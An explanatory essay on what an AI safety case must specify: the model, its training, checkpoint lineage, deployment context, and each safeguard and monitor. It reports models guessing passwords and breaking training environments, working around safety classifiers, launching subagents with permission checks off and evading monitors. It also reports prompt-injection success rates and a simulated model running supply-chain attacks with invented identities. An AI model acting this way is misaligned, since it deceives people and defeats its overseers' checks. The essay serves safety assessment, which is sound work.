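# Specifying an AI system and its deployment context in a safety case

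## What is the scope of a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. The organisation that builds the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as opening a plant or releasing a product. A reviewer then checks it, and the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, relies on it. Much of the later literature repeats the wording of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which says the argument must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The application and environment define the scope of the safety case, which is the set of conditions under which its conclusion holds.

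Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable in existence. The influential paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case for these models into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough, typically a ceiling on the probability of some amount of harm. The arguments are smaller claims which, if all true, imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test results, expert judgement and records of how the developer plans to respond to an incident. The objectives, arguments and evidence all depend on the scope, because every test result is for a particular version of a system under particular conditions of use.

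Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to persuade them that it is safe. Documents alone are not enough. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, reports that he often saw industrial safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis but almost no explanation of how the analysis related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument.

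### Origins in nuclear power and offshore oil

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and gas followed after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, and Britain has had specific regulations on safety cases for offshore installations since 1992. Railways adopted them after two accidents in the late 1980s, at King's Cross and Clapham. High-rise housing did so most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died.

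Before these accidents, regulators had mostly prescribed designs, and an operator would argue that its plant was safe because it had followed the code. Kelly points out that there had been safety standards and some concern for safety at Piper Alpha and Clapham, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought the dangers through systematically. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met the goal, by whatever means suit the system. This approach is attractive where technology changes faster than the rules, which is much of the reason Buhl and colleagues recommend it for AI.

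The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible, and that there is no conclusive evidence they are useful. AI developers are at an early stage of using them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

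### A system and a setting

Kelly writes that "context-free safety is impossible to argue" and invites the reader to try it with a house brick. A brick in a wall poses little danger, but the same brick on a window ledge above a busy pavement is a hazard, and testing the brick alone would not reveal the difference.

An AI model, the system built around it and the deployment context are easy to confuse. The model is the trained network, whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The system is the model together with its safeguards, tools and surrounding software. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. The deployment context is who can use the system, by what route, with what permissions and for what purposes.

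The same model may need quite different safety arguments depending on how it is released. With access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its hosting partners, which can inspect and refuse users' requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model.

Habli and colleagues apply the distinction to a capability that worries many developers, helping a non-expert produce a known biological threat. They argue that a model cannot cause this harm on its own. Someone has to want to do it, have the materials, and use some software to get the knowledge out of the model. A developer could therefore act at several points outside the model to prevent the harm, and a reviewer who knows only the model's test scores cannot tell whether the developer has done so.

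The argument in a safety case depends on the setting, even within one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. In research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed computing environments), and it trains frontier models without live internet access. As more people gain access to a model, OpenAI relies more on the model's trained behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Evidence that a sandbox holds would support the argument in the first stage but add little in the last, when the model is working on a customer's computer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the setting in its definition, under which a safety case concerns an AI system "within a particular training or deployment context".

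### What the scope has to contain

Buhl and colleagues ask for three things in the scope:

1. A detailed specification of the system (its architecture, training process and safeguards) and of the intended deployment context, for instance whether the developer will release the weights or offer the model only through an API.
2. An overview of which changes the safety case already covers and which would require an updated one. The change may be to the system, such as further fine-tuning after release, or to the context, such as opening access to more people.
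3. Any other limits. These include how long the safety case stays valid (two years, say), what the developer is assuming, and which uses fall outside it. Medical diagnosis is their example of an excluded use.

Much of this is ordinary engineering practice. Kelly expects a safety case report to identify the system's version, its expected lifetime and, if it is part of a larger system, its boundaries and interfaces. He also expects the report to list exclusions, though he mentions only sabotage.

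That exclusion does not transfer well to frontier AI, where deliberate misuse by hostile people is a central concern. A developer who ruled it out of scope would omit much of what the safety case is for. Excluding particular uses raises a similar but milder problem. A developer can write that its model is not for medical diagnosis, but people will still ask it to diagnose their symptoms. Buhl and colleagues note that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent the uses it has excluded. Without that explanation, the exclusion narrows the safety case but does not reduce the risk.

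### The sample case

Buhl and colleagues also sketch a safety case for an imaginary system, hereafter the sample case. Its specification is short:

- The model is a deep-learning network with one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers inside it.
- The developer pre-trained it on web text from the Common Crawl archive, using 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic).
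- The developer then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. The aim was a model that is helpful, harmless and honest.
- Anyone with a free online account can use the model through an API.
- An AI assistant monitors activity and reports suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff.

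The scope also allows a margin for later gains in capability, and the developer must prepare a new safety case once those gains use up the margin.

The objectives include the risk limit. Risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10^-7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. At that rate, one would expect a single such event in ten million years, so nobody could confirm that the system stays below the limit just by observing it. The developer has to argue that it does. The sample case argues from inability, claiming that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers who attack the system, and a consultation with experts on where the dangerous thresholds lie.

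Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. They do not claim that a safety case with this structure or content would be sufficient or sound, even for near-future systems.

The choice of argument affects how much a safety case relies on the details of its specification. If a model cannot help anyone kill a thousand people, it matters less who holds an account or how well the monitoring works. The tools and software people attach to the model still matter because they can raise its capabilities, which is the reason for the margin. Buhl and colleagues expect arguments from inability to stop working as models cross dangerous thresholds. A developer must then argue that its safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. If it relies on the safeguards, its argument depends on the two lines about accounts and monitoring, which look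 like background in the sample case.

### Facts and assumptions

Suppose a developer writes that all requests pass through a classifier, a program that sorts them into permitted and forbidden. This is a described fact, which a reviewer can check by looking at how the software routes requests. Suppose the developer also writes that the classifier resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard. This is a prediction about how the classifier will handle attempts the developer may not have thought of, so a reviewer can't confirm it from a diagram of the software. If the prediction is wrong, the safety argument can fail even though every described fact is true.

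Buhl and colleagues include assumptions in the scope, and their example is resistance to jailbreaks. The safety case then concludes that the system is safe enough provided that the safeguard holds. This conditional conclusion is honest, but whoever decides on a release needs to know how likely the condition is to hold. The developer therefore needs evidence for that likelihood, since it could otherwise reach any conclusion by choosing the right assumptions.

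The sample case mixes facts and assumptions, sometimes in one sentence. It is a fact that the developer fine-tuned the model with human feedback, but the model's harmlessness is an assumption until someone tests it. Similarly, the monitor exists and sends its reports to a member of staff, but the specification doesn't state how many real breaches the monitor catches or whether the staff member reads the reports in time to act on them.

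A failed attack by a red team, people whose job is to break a safeguard, could count as evidence that the safeguard works. AISI cautions that such a failure carries weight only if there is reason to think the team was capable and had a strong incentive to succeed. It also matters whether the rules let attackers refine a jailbreak over many attempts, since a classifier that withstands one attempt per attacker may fail against repeated attempts. If the safety case contains an estimate of how often the model refuses harmful requests, Buhl and colleagues want the developer to track the actual rate after release.

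Some assumptions concern other people's systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to diagramming safety arguments, recommends documenting when the safe operation of one system depends on another, for instance as an assumption. If a developer's model runs on a hosting partner's servers, for example, the developer's argument assumes that the partner's security is adequate unless the developer can show that it is.

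A safety case can also depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet. AISI says a safety case written now for models much more capable than today's would have to assume the results of future experiments or the availability of methods that do not yet exist.

### How broad a scope can be

The sample case covers a system that anyone can use for nearly anything. Buhl and colleagues warn that this will usually be so, because frontier models are general-purpose and developers have so far released them widely for open-ended use. Such broad use makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one.

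Habli and colleagues complain more strongly that work on frontier AI safety cases examines capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment environment. Buhl and colleagues partly answer this by using "operational context" broadly enough to include widespread, open-ended use. The sample case does name a setting, with free accounts and a monitored API that affect the risk, but it doesn't say what people will use the model for. The criticism seems right here, because without knowing the uses, nobody can list the hazards as an engineer would for a car or a hospital ward.

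As one remedy, Buhl and colleagues suggest writing narrower safety cases, for specific applications instead of general release. A developer might cover only the use of a model as a coding assistant inside one firm, where it knows the users and can list their tools and permissions. But a narrower scope also excludes beneficial uses. Buhl and colleagues think that developers and society have an interest in wider scopes wherever assurance is possible, and they leave open whether methods of risk assessment will improve enough to support them.

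A developer can also narrow the scope to one stage of a model's life. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, for example, cover reinforcement-learning training but not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to this kind of division. They note that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. They argue that separate safety cases for separate stages hide how much the stages depend on each other. Buhl and colleagues agree at least that a developer should begin the safety case during development and keep it up to date after release. A safety case for a single stage might still meet the objection if the developer records whatever that stage inherits from earlier ones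 as assumptions and supplies evidence for them.

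## What should be said about the model and its training?

A description of a model can be as short as its product name or as long as a full training log. Buhl and colleagues ask for the architecture and the training process but do not list everything that belongs under each. A developer can decide what to include by asking, for each item, which claim in the safety argument would fail or become impossible to check without it.

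### Architecture

Many of the largest current models are mixtures of experts. Such a network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number of active parameters, which are those used to process any one token. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives both sizes for two open-weight models. The larger has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and the smaller has 284 billion, with 13 billion active.

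A model's active parameters largely determine how much computation each token takes, while its total parameter count determines how much memory is needed to run it. Even at four bits per parameter, the larger DeepSeek model would fill about 800 gigabytes and the smaller about 142. A developer who argues that few people could run or retrain its published weights is relying on the total parameter count. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this kind of argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. They expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and skill.

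The types of input and output used in a test limit what it can show. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of virology only with typed questions, the result does not cover a user who uploads an image. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a virology test whose questions contain images. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

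Context length is the amount of text a model can process at once, and it affects any claim that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. The DeepSeek models accept a million tokens, enough for several books. Tse and colleagues point out that removing hazardous text from the training data limits what a model knows but doesn't stop it from using hazardous text that someone supplies later. Before claiming that a model can't help with a task because it lacks the knowledge, a developer has to test it with the relevant documents in its context.

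Many models also reason at length before they answer, and the amount of reasoning can change a safety result. Anthropic tested its models as coding assistants against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 19% of the time when the model reasoned first and 40% when it did not. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded slightly more often with reasoning (91%) than without it (85%). Anthropic also found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model think, and corrected the settings. If a specification omits the reasoning setting, a reviewer can't tell which of these numbers applies.

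If people can read the model's reasoning, a developer may want to argue that a monitor would notice the model planning something harmful. That argument works only if the text reflects what the model is actually doing. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The specification should also state whether the developer trained on the reasoning text, since rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide unacceptable reasoning. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to avoid such training.

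### Training

The developer should report the model's training compute, with pre-training separate from later stages. In the sample case, Buhl and colleagues use training compute to set part of the margin for later gains. They allow for further training equal to about 10% of pre-training compute, which is about 10^25 FLOP for a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders cannot work out this margin unless the developer discloses the pre-training compute.

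The data cut-off is the latest date covered by the training data. It supports the claim that a test score reflects skill rather than memory. Anthropic gives a cut-off of June 2026 for the Fable and Mythos models it released that September, so their training data may include any test that was public before June. Data collection dates are less informative. In a training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that its web crawler collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026, but a reader can't determine from those dates which pages Anthropic used.

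Filtering the pre-training data matters most when a developer claims that its model never learned something dangerous. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe mixed results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In several recent studies, filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but another team found its filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on implementation details. They find precise comparison difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out and how much compute the filtering took.

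Without those two numbers, it is hard to tell from the gpt-oss result whether filtering can achieve little even when done well, or whether this filter just removed too little. Few developers may be willing to adopt a method that works by discarding a large part of biology. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that used less than 1% of the compute of the training that followed, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Removing whole fields of science seems to build more durable safeguards than removing niche topics or examples of toxic language.

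Model cards tend to describe filtering in general terms. Anthropic writes that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and it uses the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub. Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification could mean removing spam or removing instructions for growing pathogens, and only the second would help an argument about biological weapons.

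After pre-training, further stages of training turn the text predictor into an assistant. For V4, DeepSeek-AI first trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist learned from chosen examples and then through reinforcement learning, with reward models scoring its answers. DeepSeek-AI then trained a single model to imitate the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities its teachers would have assigned.

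A reviewer needs to know about the teacher models because, if a developer filtered hazardous knowledge out of the student's data but not the teacher's, the student could still learn it from the teacher's outputs. Synthetic data carries the same risk. Anthropic discloses that it used synthetic data "generated by other models" but does not name them in its account of the training data. Knowing which models were used would also help reviewers judge how independent the tests are. In Anthropic's automated audit, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored transcripts of Mythos 5.1's behaviour. If Mythos 5.1 learned from Mythos 5's outputs, the two could share blind spots.

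In reinforcement learning, a model practises in simulated tasks, called environments, and graders score the outcome. A developer who says it trained a model to behave well assumes that the graders rewarded good behaviour. In some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks, the model faced a login screen but had not been given a password. The scoring favoured attempts that got past the screen, for instance by guessing common passwords. Anthropic then built a test from environments without this fault and found that all its production models tried to guess passwords every time. In about a fifth of runs, Mythos 5.1 also made more serious attempts to break the environment.

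When Anthropic audited its computer-use environments, it found that around half rewarded hacking or made it easy, and it removed those environments from future training runs. It had checked the environments before use, but with older models that could not find some of the tricks. A list of environments should therefore include how the developer checked them and with which model. In one large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 gained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models, so the audit should not be read as showing that it cheats more than its predecessors in general.

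### Checkpoint identity and lineage

All these facts describe a particular checkpoint, which is one saved version of the weights. Product names don't reliably identify the checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses one name for a family of three models, with safeguards tailored to each. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file, would identify the checkpoint exactly, and a developer could publish the hash without publishing the weights.

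The model's identity should include its numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Rounding to fewer bits saves memory but changes the weights slightly, so test results at 16 bits may not apply to a model deployed at four. DeepSeek-AI stores most of V4's expert weights at four bits and simulated the rounding during training so that the model would adapt to it. It also wrote software meant to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use. Tse and colleagues include rounding among the changes open-weight developers should consider when testing whether safeguards last.

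The developer of a hosted model can replace the checkpoint without changing the model's name. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), which compares two models as simulated survey respondents, notes that researchers can keep an open-weight model unchanged and rerun it indefinitely, whereas hosted commercial versions can drift. A developer that serves a model through an API therefore needs to record which checkpoint it served and when.

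The specification should also name the checkpoint's parents, the models from which the developer trained it, because developers often reuse evidence from one checkpoint for another. For example, Anthropic concludes in its card that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In the summary of findings, Anthropic states that "all the evaluations in this section" used the final snapshot, but according to the detailed account, participants in the expert sessions generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot. They used this version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have lowered the scores.

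If a developer cites those sessions as evidence about the released model, the argument has three steps:

1. Experts who worked with the earlier snapshot judged that it fell short of a world-leading specialist.
2. The final snapshot is not enough better at these tasks to close the gap.
3. The final snapshot therefore falls short too.

The expert sessions support only the first step. The second step is the bridging claim, and Anthropic's description of the snapshot as "earlier (but representative)" states that claim but is not evidence for it. A developer could support the claim by listing the training done between the two snapshots and running the same automated tests on both. It also helps if the earlier snapshot's result leaves room for improvement. The biologists gave a median score of 2 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert.

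The two snapshots also differ in their safeguards. The sessions with the helpful-only version may have underestimated the released model's capabilities, even though the helpful-only version refuses less. Anthropic cites poor technical calibration as one reason for thinking that Mythos 5.1 falls short, and it concedes that calibration problems may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Anthropic ran its automated tests for new biological weapons on the final version, so the safety case doesn't need a separate argument that those results apply to the released model.

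More can go wrong when the two checkpoints belong to different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) the company had assessed as very low. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one dangerous task, so a developer who borrows evidence in this way has to compare the models task by task. The borrowed assessment may also change. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

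Pooling results from several snapshots of a model hides the need to argue that evidence from earlier snapshots applies to the final one. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). The sample of 1,000 transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots and the final one. Finding no sandbagging in the sample would be reassuring about the final snapshot only if enough of the transcripts came from it, so a developer should report results for each snapshot separately.

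### Whether only behaviour matters

A sceptic might object that architecture and compute predict risk poorly and that reviewers should judge a model by what it does, and there is some evidence for this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares how well systems find errors in papers. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, found 48.8%, while GLM-5.3, with about a quarter as many parameters, found 51.5%. DeepSeek-AI reports that its smaller V4 model does about as well as the larger one on reasoning tasks when given more time to reason, though it has less knowledge. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a practical theory for predicting a frontier model's capabilities from its architecture and data.

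The sceptic is right that "our model is small, so it is safe" is a bad argument. But behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thought to try, and Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Facts about training can help, as the password guessing shows. Anthropic's staff noticed it by reviewing training episodes, and only then wrote a test for it and found the same behaviour in every production model.

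A model's size can also affect how a reviewer should interpret a behavioural result. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them widens with scale. A reassuring test of the safeguarded version therefore leaves more unknown about a large model than about a small one. If a developer can show that it removed a subject from the training data, a reviewer has some reason to expect the model to fail on questions about that subject that the tests did not include. All these facts support a claim alongside the tests, but none of them would be enough alone.

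### Two documents from 2026

DeepSeek-AI's technical report and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 disclose quite different things.

| Item | *DeepSeek-V4* (open weights) | Anthropic (closed weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active; 284 billion total, 13 billion active | Not in the account of training |
| Context, input and output | One million tokens of context | Text output only; some tests use image input |
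| Pre-training data | 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, 32 trillion for the smaller | Types of source, including other models' outputs; cut-off of June 2026 |
| Later training | Specialist models, reinforcement learning, then distillation | Broad description, plus a detailed review of faulty environments |
| Precision | Four bits for most expert weights | Not in the account of training |
| Checkpoint | Published for download, as a preview version | Final snapshot unless stated otherwise; some tests on earlier ones |

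The DeepSeek figures are detailed enough for an outsider to estimate the training compute. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP, for the larger model. This is a tenth of the figure in the sample case. Anthropic's account of its training includes neither the active parameter count nor the token count needed for this estimate. However, it reports in detail what went wrong in training and how the model misbehaved afterwards, while the section headings of *DeepSeek-V4* cover benchmarks and real-world tasks but do not mention safety.

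Part of this difference comes from the form of release. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as including the weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model, so anyone who downloads it can check its size and precision. Tse and colleagues note that most open-weight releases omit the datasets and the training pipeline, so the training history usually can't be checked this way. In the Korean survey study, the closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a documented data cut-off, but the open-weight model, K-EXAONE, did not.

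Neither document is a safety case, and a developer might give a reviewer details in confidence that it would not publish. A reviewer working from these two documents would ask Anthropic for the model's size, its training compute, and a record of the training between the tested snapshots and the released one. The reviewer would ask DeepSeek-AI for the kind of review that found the password guessing.

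## What should be said about safeguards and surrounding software?

A hash identifies a model's weights exactly, but the same weights can behave very differently depending on the software around them. Some of the difference comes from safeguards, and the rest comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps (benchmark reports often call it a harness). Two releases from September 2026 show how large each effect can be.

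### One set of weights, several systems

In the first case, Anthropic released one set of weights as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, starting with biology. A third product, Claude Security, also runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans code for vulnerabilities, and any enterprise customer can use it.

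The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. In Fable 5.1, a filter checks for such requests and, on most interfaces, passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter triggered consistently across Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would. That conclusion depends on the filter as much as the model, and it holds only while the filter keeps catching requests from people trying to evade it.

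Even a change to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) can affect safety. On single harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the API with no system prompt and 99.53% of the time on claude.ai with one, a drop in the failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%.

A product name does not always specify the configuration. Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 as having relaxed safeguards and, a page later, as having none. The chapter on harmful requests uses the names Fable and Mythos mostly interchangeably. Where their meanings differ, the difference is between the website and the API, not between the two products.

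The second case concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports headline scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

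The difference in reasoning settings explains little of the gap between those two scores. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other. With reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

People can easily lose track of the harness when they repeat a score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

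ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a test of dangerous capabilities could understate what a model can do for the same reason. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities therefore has to test it with a scaffold at least as good as one an attacker could build. The specification should list the scaffold's tools, what information the model keeps between steps, its budget of time or tokens, and whether the model can start more copies of itself. AISI has found that raising the computation budget changes the capability that a test measures.

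A list of tools may also be incomplete if the model can run code, because it can then write tools that the developer never listed. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra built game-specific tools, including a maze solver that it later extended to deal with moving patrols.

### Where safeguards sit and who can switch them off

A safeguard can be in the model's weights, in the software around it, or in the organisation that runs it, and its location largely determines who can switch it off.

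Refusal training and data filtering shape the model's weights. Users can't switch these safeguards off, though a jailbreak may get around refusal training. The developer can switch them off by serving another checkpoint, such as a helpful-only version. Anyone able to fine-tune the model can also remove them, since Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They note that researchers have demonstrated some of these attacks through fine-tuning APIs, which don't give customers access to the weights. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

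The software around a model includes input and output classifiers, system prompts, tool permissions and monitoring. Whoever runs the servers, usually the developer or a hosting partner, can switch off most of it. Customers control some of it too. A company that builds a product on the API writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't get the benefit of the claude.ai prompt unless it adds something similar. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without any of this software.

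A specification that lists only people under "who can disable this" is incomplete if the model itself can disable a safeguard, as sometimes happens. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it launched subagents, or helper copies, with permission checks turned off. These incidents were fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task.

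The organisation runs account checks, staff review and weight security. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted checkpoints, tighter access controls, and monitoring that pages staff who can stop a workload. Managers can switch such measures off deliberately or let them lapse, for example by not replacing a reviewer who leaves. Weight security deserves its own entry because a thief who copies the weights can run them without the classifiers, the account checks or the reviewers.

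Some safeguards involve both the model and the software around it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This stricter behaviour is in the weights, but it takes effect only if the flagging system identifies the user. Anthropic's cyber filter begins with a probe that reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The probe is separate software, so an operator could leave it out.

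### An entry for each safeguard

The specification should answer seven questions about each safeguard, because a statement like "The system has a misuse monitor" gives a reviewer little to check. The table applies these questions to the monitor in the sample case, an AI assistant that watches activity and reports suspected breaches to a member of staff. The last column gives an invented example of a fuller entry.

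| Question | In the sample case | A fuller entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What should it stop? | Breaches of the usage policy | Help with mass-casualty attacks, counted separately from minor breaches |
| Where does it run? | Not stated | On the developer's servers, after each conversation, so it can report harm but not block it |
| Which traffic does it cover? | "Activity" | All API conversations in all languages, but not employees' internal use |
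| How often does it miss a breach or raise a false alarm? | Not stated | Misses 10% of serious breaches; flags 0.1% of harmless conversations |
| What does it depend on? | A member of staff who receives reports | Complete logs, a named version of the monitoring model, and enough staff to read every report within a day |
| Who can disable it? | Not stated | Two engineers acting together, with a record of each change |
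| What happens when it fails? | Not stated | During an outage, the API stops accepting requests after ten minutes; after a miss, only the model's own refusals remain |

Even with the low error rates in the fuller entry, the monitor could produce far more reports than one person can read. Suppose the API handles ten million conversations a day, 100 of which are serious breaches. The monitor catches 90 of them but also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one report in a hundred is real. A staff member who reads one report a minute for eight hours gets through 480, under 5% of the total. If the reports arrive in no particular order, that person will see about four of the 100 breaches, even though the monitor caught 90. The developer could hire more readers or rank the reports by severity, but a reviewer can't tell whether either is necessary without the false-alarm rate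 and the volume of traffic.

The safety case should state which version of which model serves as the monitor, because the miss rate depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. In LinuxArena, a test in which a model attempts hidden side tasks, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor. Mythos 5.1's success rate at evading it was 22% without reasoning first and 13.9% with reasoning. If a developer upgrades the watched model but keeps the same monitor, the old miss rate no longer applies.

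Anthropic publishes answers to much of the template for the cyber filter on Fable 5.1. The filter is meant to stop offensive uses. For example, it blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs but allows searching for them in source code, which defenders are more likely to have. The activation probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. In Anthropic's coverage test, the filter reached the maximum score for catching harmful examples, but it may still miss some in use, where attackers can retry. It blocks legitimate defensive coding less often than the filter on Fable 5 did, but more often than the one on Opus 5.

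### Naming the configuration in a test result

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a test whose result can't be interpreted without knowing the configuration. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it a cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the attacks had no effect on real systems.

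According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out such an attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

For these tests, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this behaviour, to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The 29.2% applies to Astra without its classifiers in this simulation. It is not an estimate of how often the public product completes such attacks, because the classifiers might stop many of them.

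If a developer tests only with the classifiers on and no attack succeeds, a reviewer can't tell whether the model behaved well or the classifiers caught everything. This matters if the developer later relaxes the classifiers for a customer. A safety case that relies on safeguards needs tests with them off to show what they have to handle, and tests with them on to show what still gets through.

The instructions are part of the configuration too. Help Net Security reports that AISI rewrote Astra's instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local parts of the environment, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A different reply might have changed how often it completed these attacks. AISI considers the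 main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour.

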